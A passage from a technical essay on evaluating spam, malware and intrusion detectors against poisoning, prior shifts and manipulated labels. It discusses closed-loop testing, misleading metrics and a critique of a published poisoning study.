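- The share of malicious items in the test data must be realistic, which they put at about 10% for Android apps.

Kan and colleagues measured two well-known detectors by F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1. In ten-fold cross-validation, the detectors scored 0.85 and 0.84. When trained on apps from 2014 and tested on the following four years without retraining, they averaged 0.50 and 0.49. The random splits in cross-validation put variants of most malware families into both training and test data, whereas a deployed detector also has to classify malware from families that did not exist when it was trained.

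The averages use a measure called area under time (AUT). If P(k) is performance in period k and there are N periods, then

AUT = 1/(N − 1) · Σ [P(k) + P(k + 1)] / 2

where the sum runs from k = 1 to N − 1. An average over four years can hide a collapse. The detector that averaged 0.50 scored 0.75 over the first three months and 0.14 over the last three.

These tests include no simulated attacker, so they measure how far performance falls as apps and malware change over time. An attack test needs the same baseline, because otherwise the designer would blame the attacker for losses that would have happened anyway. A flood of attack items also changes the share of malicious items, which the third rule requires to be realistic, so the designer should score ordinary traffic and attack items separately.

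Some current research uses time-aware testing. *DRMD* (2025), for example, evaluates a malware detector using all three rules and AUT. But evaluation mistakes have been common. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten pitfalls and found at least three in every paper. In 73% of the papers, training relied at least in part on information that would not be available in practice, such as future data. More than half gave an inadequate account of possible attackers.

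If the planted messages in a simulated attack come from a different year or mail system than the rest, the classifier can partly learn to recognise their source. Arp and colleagues found a similar shortcut in a malware detector trained on harmless apps from Google Play and malware from Chinese app stores. It detected 96% of the malware, but only 85% when the malware also came from Google Play. One of its strongest signs of a harmless app was the web address of Google Play, so it had partly learned to recognise the store.

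Uncertain labels cause a further problem. Kan and colleagues left out apps that only a few virus scanners had flagged, which made up about 9% of the source collection. Arp and colleagues advise against removing uncertain items from test data, since a deployed detector has to judge them too, and recommend waiting until the labels are stable.

### A closed-loop test

A closed-loop test runs the whole system over a stream of data, so that each verdict can influence later training. For the company's spam filter, it could work as follows:

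1. **Divide the data by time.** Use the earliest months to choose the features, thresholds and retraining rules, and keep the rest for the test.
2. **Set aside a trusted sample.** From each week, take random messages before the filter judges them and have analysts label them. The filter never trains on these messages, and the attacker cannot add to them, remove them or change their labels.
3. **Limit the attacker.** Specify the goal, the maximum share of traffic, the labels that the attacker can influence, the information available, and the start and end dates.
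4. **Make a clean run.** The filter judges each message with its current model. Labels arrive after a realistic delay and from the source used in practice, such as the filter's own verdicts or user corrections. The filter then retrains on its normal schedule.
5. **Make an attacked run.** Use the same stream and the same random choices, but add the attacker's messages or false labels. The attacker may use only information that would be available at that moment.
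6. **Score both versions.** After each update, test both filters on the trusted sample from the following week. The difference between them is the effect of the attack.
7. **Repeat the comparison** with other start dates and random choices.

Both runs should include everything that affects training in practice, including drift detectors, filters for unusual data and rules for restoring an old model. Yang and colleagues found that an attack can work differently against a classifier with a drift detector than against the classifier alone.

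For delayed labels, *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) describes a queue that stores each item with the prediction made on arrival. When the label comes, the learner trains on the item, but the score uses the stored prediction. If a later version of the model were scored instead, the result could reflect information that was not available when the item arrived.

The trusted sample is necessary because labels from normal use can be misleading. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) distinguishes random audits, which give an unbiased score apart from sampling error, from labels that depend on the model's own decisions, which can bias which items are labeled. In the earlier flood example, if the company checks only delivered mail, the share of errors it finds falls from 2.4% to 0.8% during the flood because less spam gets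 through. The score includes none of the additional false alarms, because those messages were never delivered.

Prati and de Faria also estimate missing labels from the classifier's probabilities, after adjusting the probabilities to match observed frequencies. On real data, this method recovered the true recall in some settings but only partly corrected precision and F1. If nobody audits flagged items, the operator cannot check the estimates for those items. An attacker who has distorted the probabilities would also distort the correction, so this method cannot replace the trusted sample.

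Several recent studies test parts of this loop:

- *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) adapts a detector to each month's data and attacks it in the next, over five pairs of months. It covers repeated adaptation under evasion.
- *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) has one classifier label data for the next and varies the share of attack samples that receive a false label. It keeps the classes balanced, so it does not measure damage from a shifted prior.
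- *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (2026) adds manipulated malware to a feed of new training data. Detection suffered when these samples carried a "harmless" label and remained stable when the labels were correct.

Research on poisoning throughout an online learner's life is less developed. *Online AutoML* (2026), which tests automatically configured online learners on data from connected devices, describes poisoning of such systems as sparsely studied. *ADAPT*, the self-training malware detector, leaves defences against poisoning to future work.

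### What to vary and what to report

Testing a classifier at only one attack strength gives a poor picture of its performance under attack. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) recommend plotting a security evaluation curve, which shows performance as attack strength increases. For poisoning, strength could be the share of training data that the attacker supplies. The curve starts at the classifier's performance without an attack and shows whether performance then falls gradually or suddenly.

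Evaluating an online learner requires more than one such curve, because the timing of an attack also matters. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) describes an attacker by the number of training rounds affected, the budget for each round and the pattern of the changes. A designer can vary all three, along with the attacker's knowledge, access to labels and label delay.

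For each combination, the report should give both error rates before, during and after the attack, the worst point, and the time to recovery. The following table does this for false alarms in the earlier flood example. The filter now uses its own verdicts as labels and updates its prior with a forgetting step of 0.001. The flood lasts five days. Recovery ends when the false-alarm rate falls below 1.5%; the rate in the clean run is 1.1%. A second version of the filter caps its estimated prior at 20%.

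| Flood messages a day | Share of all mail | Worst false-alarm rate, no limit | Recovery, no limit | Worst false-alarm rate, 20% limit | Recovery, 20% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.1% | – | 1.1% | – |
| 100 | 9% | 2.3% | 1.4 days | 2.3% | 1.4 days |
| 200 | 17% | 3.3% | 2.1 days | 2.5% | 1.6 days |
| 400 | 29% | 4.8% | 2.7 days | 2.5% | 1.6 days |
| 800 | 44% | 7.3% | 3.2 days | 2.5% | 1.6 days |

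The strongest flood raises false alarms to 7.3%, but would raise them to only 6.7% with correct labels, so a test without feedback would slightly understate the damage. Misses among ordinary spam fall from 24% to 6% during this flood, so a report that covered only misses would show an improvement.

The recovery times also depend on where the filter applies the limit. In the table, it limits the stored estimate. If it limits only the value it uses for decisions, the stored estimate still rises to about 50%, and recovery from the strongest flood takes about three days instead of 1.6. The worst false-alarm rate is 2.5% either way, so only a test that continues after the attack would show the difference.

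Some learners need a much longer follow-up, such as continual learners that keep old examples in a replay buffer and train on them again at every update. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) points out that a falsely labelled example in this buffer is reused each time, so the damage can accumulate. The test should therefore continue at least until such examples have left the buffer. If the learner never deletes them, the evaluator should report whether performance was still falling when the test stopped.

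The worst point is sensitive to chance. Suppose the trusted sample contains 1,000 legitimate messages a week and the true false-alarm rate is always 1.1%. The highest of 20 weekly results is typically about 1.7%, even without an attack. The designer should therefore compare the worst week in the attacked run with the same week in the clean run, and repeat both runs to see how much the difference varies.

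Attack strength can also be hard to define. In the *Gray-Box Poisoning* experiment, 2.85% poisoned data reduced recall to 86%, while 6.73% left it at 93%. The smaller share consisted of malware with only two small changes each, and the larger share of malware with many more changes. The run with lower recall also had a higher decision threshold, 0.79 rather than 0.70, and only half as many false alarms, so the threshold may explain part of the lost recall. A curve of performance against attack strength is easiest to interpret if only one aspect of the attack changes at a time and the false-alarm rate stays fixed.

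### Choosing between clean accuracy and robustness

The curves of two classifiers can cross, as they did for the two kernel settings. The choice then depends on how often attacks happen and how strong they are. Let c be the performance that the more robust classifier loses in normal periods, and g the performance that it saves during an attack. If a share q of all periods is under attack, the robust classifier is better on average when

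q > c / (c + g)

If a robust classifier performs half a percentage point worse in normal weeks and ten points better in attack weeks, it performs better on average when more than about 5% of weeks are under attack. However, the share of weeks under attack, q, can depend on the choice of classifier, because attackers have more reason to attack a weak one. An operator who chooses a weak classifier because attacks have been rare may therefore see more of them.

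Making a classifier robust to attack may also add errors that appear only when the data really change. In the flood example, fixing the prior at 10% avoids about 33 errors on each day of a blatant flood. When the same number of extra messages are ordinary spam, the fixed prior causes about 91 additional errors a day. If all errors count equally, the fixed prior is better only when there are almost three times as many days with blatant floods as days with real increases in spam. A test without real changes in the data would not show the additional errors.

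*REPLICANT* (2026) found a similar conflict over three years of malware data. Without adaptation, the average F1 score was 27 out of 100, and an attacker who knew the model evaded detection in 99.9% of attempts. Retraining on new samples chosen for labelling raised the F1 score to 50 but reduced the attacker's success rate only to 98.2%. Training on simulated attacks cut the success rate to nearly zero but raised the F1 score only to 29.5. Combining the two methods handled change better than attack training alone, but the attacker's success rate rose to 19.4%.

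The results show that a detector can adapt well to ordinary change and still be almost defenceless against an attacker, so a test needs to measure both. Because these were evasion attacks and the classifier was never retrained on the attack samples, the results do not show what would happen if disguised malware entered the training data with false labels.

### Attacks that nobody imagined

A designer can simulate only attacks that someone has thought of, which is a serious limit. Biggio and Roli recount that spammers began putting their text into images around 2005. Testing a text filter on messages with added and disguised words would not have revealed this threat, because the filter did not examine images.

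A weak simulated attack can also make a classifier look safe. Biggio and Roli describe a 2013 study of a detector for malicious PDF files, in which the most aggressive attack succeeded for only 0.025% of samples. The researchers suspected that the detector's curved decision boundary made it robust. Biggio and Roli's group then developed an attack that followed the slope of the classifier's score, and later tests showed that detectors of this kind were vulnerable. The original attack had rarely succeeded because it did not suit curved boundaries.

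A successful simulated attack proves that a weakness exists under the stated conditions, but a failed one is little evidence of robustness unless the attacker tried hard to find a better method. Arp and colleagues recommend assuming an attacker who knows the system and adapts to its defences. Designers can also keep one type of attack out of development and use it only in the final test. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* similarly checks whether training against one type of attack protects against another, and gives the attacker four times as many optimisation steps in the test as in training.

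An evaluator can also make assumptions about the attacker's resources or results instead of a particular technique. In their test of the face-and-fingerprint identity check mentioned earlier, Biggio and colleagues assumed that an impostor could copy one of the two traits perfectly, without specifying how. At a threshold that normally accepted 0.1% of impostors, the system accepted about 10% of those with a perfect copy of the face and 70% of those with a perfect copy of the fingerprint. The result covers any method of forging one of these traits that works no better than a perfect copy, including methods nobody has invented yet, but it may overstate the danger from real forgeries. Similarly, the limits on how far an attacker can move a centroid detector hold for any choice of attack points within the model.

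Neither approach covers an attacker with abilities the evaluation did not assume, such as a spammer who uses images against a text filter. To catch such attacks, the operator can keep collecting the trusted sample after deployment. Analysts who check a random selection of all messages can notice image spam without having predicted it, but only after the attack has begun.

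## Which performance measures hold up when priors and labels are manipulated

An evaluator has to condense the verdicts and labels from a closed-loop test into a few numbers. Some of the most common measures stay level or improve while an attack does damage. The table shows this for the earlier flood of 800 blatant spam messages a day, which moves the filter's threshold from 2.23 to 1.50. The figures hold if the filter catches all 800.

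Precision is the share of flagged messages that are spam, and recall is the share of spam that the filter flags. F1 is 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall). Balanced error is the average of the false-alarm rate and the miss rate.

| Measure | Ordinary day | Day of the flood |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.6% | 96.3% |
| Precision | 87% | 94% |
| Recall | 78% | 99% |
| F1 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Balanced error | 11.7% | 3.7% |
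| False-alarm rate | 1.3% | 6.7% |
| False alarms per day | 12 | 60 |
| Ordinary spam missed per day | 22 | 7 |

Only the false-alarm rate and the number of false alarms show the harm. Accuracy barely changes because the filter's correct classifications of the 800 blatant spam messages offset its additional mistakes. With 8,000 of them a day, accuracy would even rise to 97.8%, although the filter would block 22% of legitimate mail. Recall is just as easy to inflate. Even if the filter missed every ordinary spam message during the flood of 800, recall would be 89%, higher than on a normal day.

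An attacker who can send harmless mail can dilute the false-alarm rate too. If the 60 false alarms occur among 900 genuine messages and 900 harmless ones from the attacker, the measured rate is 3.3% instead of 6.7%. The count stays at 60, but counts also rise when a company receives more mail. An evaluation should therefore report both the rate and the count of false alarms among legitimate items that the attacker did not supply. It should report misses the same way, separating ordinary malicious items from those in the attack. A trusted sample provides the rates, and multiplying them by the daily volume of each kind of mail gives the counts.

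### Rare attacks and the value of an alarm

A low false-alarm rate can still mean that most alarms are false. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, illustrates this with a small computer network that logs a million records a day. Two intrusions a day affect ten records each, so one record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion. If p is the share of malicious items, d the detection rate and r the false-alarm rate, then

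precision = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·r)

With a detection rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, precision is 58%. Catching every intrusion would raise it only to about 67%. If the false-alarm rate is one in 1,000, precision is at most 2%. The false-alarm rate affects precision this strongly because harmless records vastly outnumber malicious ones.

Axelsson groups the records into 100,000 events a day, so a false alarm rate of one in 1,000 means 100 false alarms a day. One security officer could perhaps check that many, but would probably stop taking them seriously. Research on operators of power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested that most people lose faith in a device when half its alarms are false. Axelsson found no comparable experiments in intrusion detection.

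An attacker can exploit this by causing false alarms. Nine extra false alarms a day would reduce precision in Axelsson's example from 58% to 12%, while the false-alarm rate would rise only from 0.001% to 0.01%. If the officer then ignores alarms, intrusions succeed even though the detector's miss rate has not changed. The attacker can hide the decline by adding 100 blatant attacks, which raise overall precision to 91%, although seven out of eight of the other alarms are still false.

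### Expected cost when the prior is uncertain

Expected cost, which the decision rule minimises for each message, can also measure a whole detector. With the same error costs F and C and a miss rate of m, the average cost per item is

(1 − p)·r·F + p·m·C

An attacker can also easily dilute this average. If both errors cost 1, the flood doubles the total daily cost but raises the average cost per message only from 0.034 to 0.037. If a false alarm costs nine times as much as a miss, the daily total rises from 126 to 548. Totals are therefore the better measure when an attacker controls part of the volume.

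The formula also requires a value for p, which the evaluator may not know and the attacker may be able to choose. Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2006), in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, therefore look for the detector with the lowest cost under the worst conditions they consider plausible. For a detector with fixed error rates, cost is linear in p, so the worst case is always at one end of the plausible range.

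In the spam illustration with equal error costs, suppose the share of ordinary spam could lie anywhere between 5% and 20%. The threshold of 2.23, which is best when the share is 10%, then has a worst-case error of 5.4%. A threshold of 1.96 lowers the worst-case error to 5.0%, but raises the error at a 5% share from 2.3% to 3.1%.

Cárdenas and colleagues also let the attacker change the error rates. A share α of normal events that would otherwise pass now causes false alarms, and a share β of attacks that the detector would otherwise catch now gets through:

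r′ = r + α(1 − r)

d′ = d(1 − β)

The method was tested on simulated computer logs from a 1998 evaluation by the US defence research agency DARPA. A simple detector flagged any program run with an unusually long input. The evaluation data contained 81,108 program runs and 13 attacks. With a penalty of 100 for a false alarm and 850 for a miss, the best length limit was 399, which gave a penalty of 28.3 per 1,000 runs. In a different three-week period, the same limit gave a penalty of 69.3 per 1,000 runs, although attacks were rarer.

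Cárdenas and colleagues then assumed an attacker with α = 0.01% and β = 10%. The best limit under these conditions was 773, with a worst-case cost of 51.9 per 1,000 runs, but its cost over the three-week period was only 27.3. The stricter assumptions had produced a limit that caused fewer false alarms, which helped because some ordinary programs in that period had long inputs.

However, the choice was close. Applying the same formula to the published error rates gives both limits a worst-case cost of about 51.9. If β were 5% instead of 10%, the original limit would be slightly better, at 45.1 against 46.7. The limit of 773 caught 10 of only 13 attacks, so its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 95%. The three-week period also came before the evaluation weeks, which reverses the order in which an operator would receive the data. The example shows how to do the calculation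 but gives little evidence that the method generally picks the better detector.

If the attacker can choose any value of p, the worst-case calculation leads to the min-max rule described earlier. When a detector outputs only yes or no, the operator may need to decide at random whether to follow it. Cárdenas and colleagues give the example of a wireless network whose nodes watch whether their neighbours forward data. The detector catches 75% of misbehaviour and wrongly reports 50% of normal behaviour. If the operator always believes the reports, a node that never misbehaves causes errors half the time. If the operator ignores a random fifth of the reports, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate are both 40%, so the attacker cannot raise the overall error rate by changing how often it misbehaves.

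### What ROC curves and AUC leave out

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold. It doesn't depend on the prior, so an evaluator can compare detectors without knowing how common attacks are. But it doesn't show which threshold the filter is using. When the flood lowers the threshold, the curve for ordinary mail stays the same, and the filter moves along it to a point with more false alarms and fewer misses.

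The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a random malicious item scores higher than a random legitimate one, with ties counted as half. In the illustration, the AUC for ordinary mail is 0.983 at any threshold. An attack that only shifts the estimated prior therefore cannot lower it, even if the filter starts to block most legitimate mail. The AUC rises to 0.998 if the evaluator includes the 800 blatant messages.

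AUC is more useful for detecting changes in the class distributions, because these can alter how the classifier ranks items, but it can still understate a targeted attack. If a spammer's campaign makes up 2% of spam and the attack moves all of it below every legitimate message in the ranking, AUC falls only from 0.983 to about 0.963.

Cárdenas and colleagues point out that ROC curves are also hard to read when attacks are rare. False-alarm rates of 0.1% and 0.5% look almost the same on a full plot. But at the share of attacks in the DARPA data, about one in 15,000, a detector that catches 70% of attacks would have a precision of 4.4% at the lower rate and 0.9% at the higher one. Cárdenas and colleagues propose plotting the detection rate against precision instead, with a separate curve for each plausible prior. These curves show how precision would fall if attacks became rarer, but the threshold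 in use still has to be marked on them.

### When the test labels are wrong

The measures so far assume correct test labels. If an attacker has relabelled part of the test data, a perfect classifier appears to make mistakes and a poisoned one may appear accurate.

Suppose the items labelled malicious include a share a of legitimate items, and those labelled legitimate include a share b of malicious ones. Suppose also that the mislabelled items are random draws from their true classes. The classifier accepts a share 1 − r of legitimate items, and each one that carries a malicious label counts as a miss. The measured miss rate is therefore

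m̃ = (1 − a)m + a(1 − r)

In the same way, detected malicious items with legitimate labels count as false alarms:

r̃ = (1 − b)r + b(1 − m)

Adding the two equations gives

m̃ + r̃ = (1 − a − b)(m + r) + a + b

Dividing by two gives the measured balanced error:

measured balanced error = (1 − a − b) · true balanced error + (a + b)/2

*Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) proves this relation for any classifier. As long as a + b is below 1, a classifier with a lower true balanced error also has a lower measured one, so the evaluator can rank classifiers correctly without knowing a, b or the true class shares.

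Accuracy lacks this property. The next table compares the filter at its normal threshold with one that blocks nothing. It uses the earlier example, in which an attacker relabels a random half of the 1,000 spam messages among 10,000 as legitimate, so a is 0 and b is 5.3%.

| Measure | Normal filter | Filter that blocks nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, correct labels | 96.6% | 90.0% |
| Accuracy, false labels | 93.8% | 95.0% |
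| Balanced error, correct labels | 11.7% | 50.0% |
| Balanced error, false labels | 13.7% | 50.0% |

The useless filter now looks better on accuracy. The normal filter's measured false-alarm rate also rises from 1.3% to 5.3%, because it correctly flags spam that was mislabeled as legitimate. An operator who trusts this figure might loosen the filter and let more spam through.

Menon and colleagues show that AUC follows the same equation as balanced error, and give evidence that essentially no other measure can be optimised without knowing how the labels were corrupted. To recover the true value of either measure, the evaluator still has to estimate a and b, for instance from an audit. Heavy contamination also makes classifiers harder to tell apart. If a + b is 0.9, a true difference of ten percentage points appears as one, so the test set needs about 100 times as many items to measure it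 with the same precision.

The equation applies to counted errors, but not directly to the smooth loss functions that many learners minimise in training. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) derives the extra term that these functions introduce. The term is constant, and therefore harmless, if the losses for the two possible labels always add up to the same number.

Balanced error can be the wrong target for a spam filter, even though it resists random label errors, because it gives both classes equal weight however rare one of them is. When 10% of mail is spam, minimising balanced error means treating a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm, but the company in the running example considers false alarms worse. Balanced error is also lower at the threshold that the flood produced, falling from 11.7% to 6.7% on ordinary mail alone when the threshold moves from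 2.23 to 1.50.

### When the attacker chooses which test labels to change

The equation for balanced error holds only if the classifier treats mislabelled items like other items of their true class. An attacker can break this condition by choosing which labels to change. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) studies the more general case where the chance of a false label can differ from item to item.

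Suppose 100 of the 1,000 spam messages in the test data belong to one attacker's campaign, and the attacker has relabelled all 100 as legitimate. Filter A catches the whole campaign and 78% of other spam. Filter B was trained on similar false labels, so it misses the whole campaign, but it catches 80% of other spam. Both filters block 1% of the 9,000 legitimate messages.

| Measure | Filter A | Filter B |
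|---|---|---|
| Miss rate, correct labels | 19.8% | 28.0% |
| Balanced error, correct labels | 10.4% | 14.5% |
| Miss rate, false labels | 22.0% | 20.0% |
| False-alarm rate, false labels | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Balanced error, false labels | 12.0% | 10.5% |

Only 1% of the labels are false, but they reverse the ranking of the two filters. The test counts filter A's catches of the campaign as errors and counts the campaign messages that filter B has learned to let through as correct. If the 100 false labels had been spread at random over all spam, filter A would still have had the lower balanced error, at 10.8% against 14.9% for filter B.

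Estimating a and b from an audit wouldn't fix the result, because both filters would receive the same correction. The evaluator would need to know which kinds of messages have false labels, or score the filters on the trusted sample.

### A poisoning study whose baseline may have learned nothing

Class shares can make published results easy to misread even when the test labels are correct. For example, *Online AutoML*, the October 2026 study of poisoning in network traffic from connected devices, trained five online learners on the IoTID20 dataset, replacing from 0% to 100% of the training labels with false ones. One of the learners was a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as new items arrive.

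Without poisoning, the Hoeffding tree had an accuracy of 0.942, a precision of 0.888 and an F1 score of 0.914. These figures did not change when 40% of the labels were false. When all the labels were false, accuracy fell to 0.058, precision to 0.003 and the F1 score to 0.006.

These numbers match a classifier that gives every item the same label. In the study's results, recall always equals accuracy, which is what happens when an evaluator averages the scores of the classes in proportion to their size. If a classifier always predicts a class with share q, the averages are

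accuracy = q

precision = q²

F1 = 2q² / (1 + q)

For q = 0.9423, this gives 0.942, 0.888 and 0.914. For the other class, whose share is 0.0577, it gives 0.058, 0.003 and 0.006. All six numbers match the published ones to three decimals. Without poisoning, two other learners had exactly the same scores as the tree, and when all labels were false, three others did. Several different learners would be very unlikely to get identical scores if they made different mistakes.

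We can only infer that the tree always predicted one class, because the study reports neither the class shares in its test data nor a table of correct and incorrect predictions. This would explain why poisoning 40% of the labels had no effect. After 40% of the labels are flipped at random, the larger class still has about 59% of them, so a learner that always predicts the most common label makes the same predictions as before. When all labels are flipped, it switches to the other class.

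The published dataset supports this reading but doesn't match it exactly. According to *AHGA-SA*, IoTID20 contains 585,710 attack records and 40,073 normal ones, so attacks make up 93.6%. *A Multi-Layer Classification Approach for Intrusion Detection in IoT Networks* also reports about 15 times as many attack records as normal ones. *Online AutoML* may have used a subset or a test period with a slightly larger share of attacks. *A Lightweight Concept Drift Detection and Adaptation Framework for IoT Data Streams* (2021), for example, used a sample of 62,578 records with a 94% majority, although it describes that majority as normal traffic.

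If attacks are the majority, as the class counts indicate, the unpoisoned tree raised an alarm on every item. It missed no attacks, but its false-alarm rate was 100%. After all the labels were flipped, it never raised an alarm. Balanced error was 50% in both cases, the same as random guessing.

The labels in IoTID20 may be unreliable. *IoTGeM* (2024) argues that the dataset's makers ignored the rules for separating attack packets from normal ones and labelled whole traffic recordings as attacks. For many attack types, it found far more records in IoTID20 than the raw data should produce. Such errors depend on which recording an item came from, so the formula for random label errors may not correct them.

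### What the other learners achieved

The same calculation helps compare the tree with learners that did distinguish the classes. If attacks made up 94.2% of the test data, accuracy and weighted precision determine both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. The table gives estimates for four models. Leveraging Bagging and Streaming Random Patches combine many trees trained on different random samples of the data. In adversarial training, the defence tested in the study, the learner also trains on attacked examples that the defender creates.

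| Model | False training labels | Accuracy | Attacks detected (estimate) | False-alarm rate (estimate) | Balanced error (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding tree | 0% | 94.2% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Leveraging Bagging | 0% | 89.8% | 92% | 50% | 29% |
| Hoeffding tree | 100% | 5.8% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Streaming Random Patches with adversarial training | 100% | 90.6% | 95% | 86% | 45% |

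Leveraging Bagging scored lower than the Hoeffding tree on accuracy and F1 on clean data, but it seems to have recognised about half of the normal traffic, while the tree recognised none. The last row shows the study's best defended model under total label flipping. Its F1 score was high, at 0.904, but by this estimate it still flagged 86% of normal traffic and was only slightly better than guessing.

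A baseline that ignores the features also cannot show how much an attack damages learning. A separate test in the study used random noise in the features instead of changed labels. Adaptive Random Forest, which also combines trees, scored 0.942 without noise and 0.981 when 40% of the training samples were noisy. The score without noise matches that of a model that always predicts the majority class, so the increase does not show that poisoning helps.

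Yang, Manias and Shami (2021), in *PWPAE*, trained a Hoeffding tree on a 1% sample of IoTID20 and reported 95.45% accuracy, 95.91% precision and 99.42% recall. If precision and recall refer to the attack class, these figures imply that attacks made up about 94.4% of the sample and that the tree wrongly flagged about 72% of normal traffic. Their own combination of learners reached 99.16% accuracy, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 14%. An accuracy gain of less than four points thus came with a fivefold reduction in false alarms.

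Evaluators can avoid this kind of confusion by including a classifier that always predicts the majority class in every comparison. In *Online AutoML*, that classifier would have had the same scores as the unpoisoned Hoeffding tree.

### Whether the defence restored the labels

*Online AutoML* reports that adversarial training raised the accuracy of Streaming Random Patches under total label flipping from 0.055 to 0.906. Much of this gain may come from the defence restoring correct labels. After the attacker alters a batch of training data, the defence makes an extra sample with the same method of attack and trains on both. If it flips labels that the attacker has already flipped, they become correct again, and the learner would train on one copy of each item with the wrong label and one with the right label.

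This explanation has some support from the results without poisoning, where adversarial training reduced the accuracy of the Hoeffding tree from 0.942 to 0.058 and that of Streaming Random Patches from 0.936 to 0.112. Extra copies with correct labels should not have lowered accuracy this much, so the defence probably flipped labels even when the attacker had not.

The learner would then have trained on equal numbers of true and false labels both with no poisoning and with total poisoning, but the false copy would come last with no poisoning and the true copy would come last with total poisoning. A learner that gives more weight to recent examples would therefore do badly with no poisoning and better with total poisoning. Streaming Random Patches follows this pattern, rising from 0.112 to 0.906, and Leveraging Bagging follows it weakly, rising from 0.429 to 0.543. Adaptive Random Forest and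 the Hoeffding Adaptive Tree, however, both do worse with total poisoning.

The second flip is therefore a plausible inference, but it explains only some of the results. Running the study's public code and recording every label before and after each step could settle whether it happened. If it did, the gain depended on an attacker who flips every label and a defender who flips them back, and we can infer little from it about a campaign that falsifies 1% of them.
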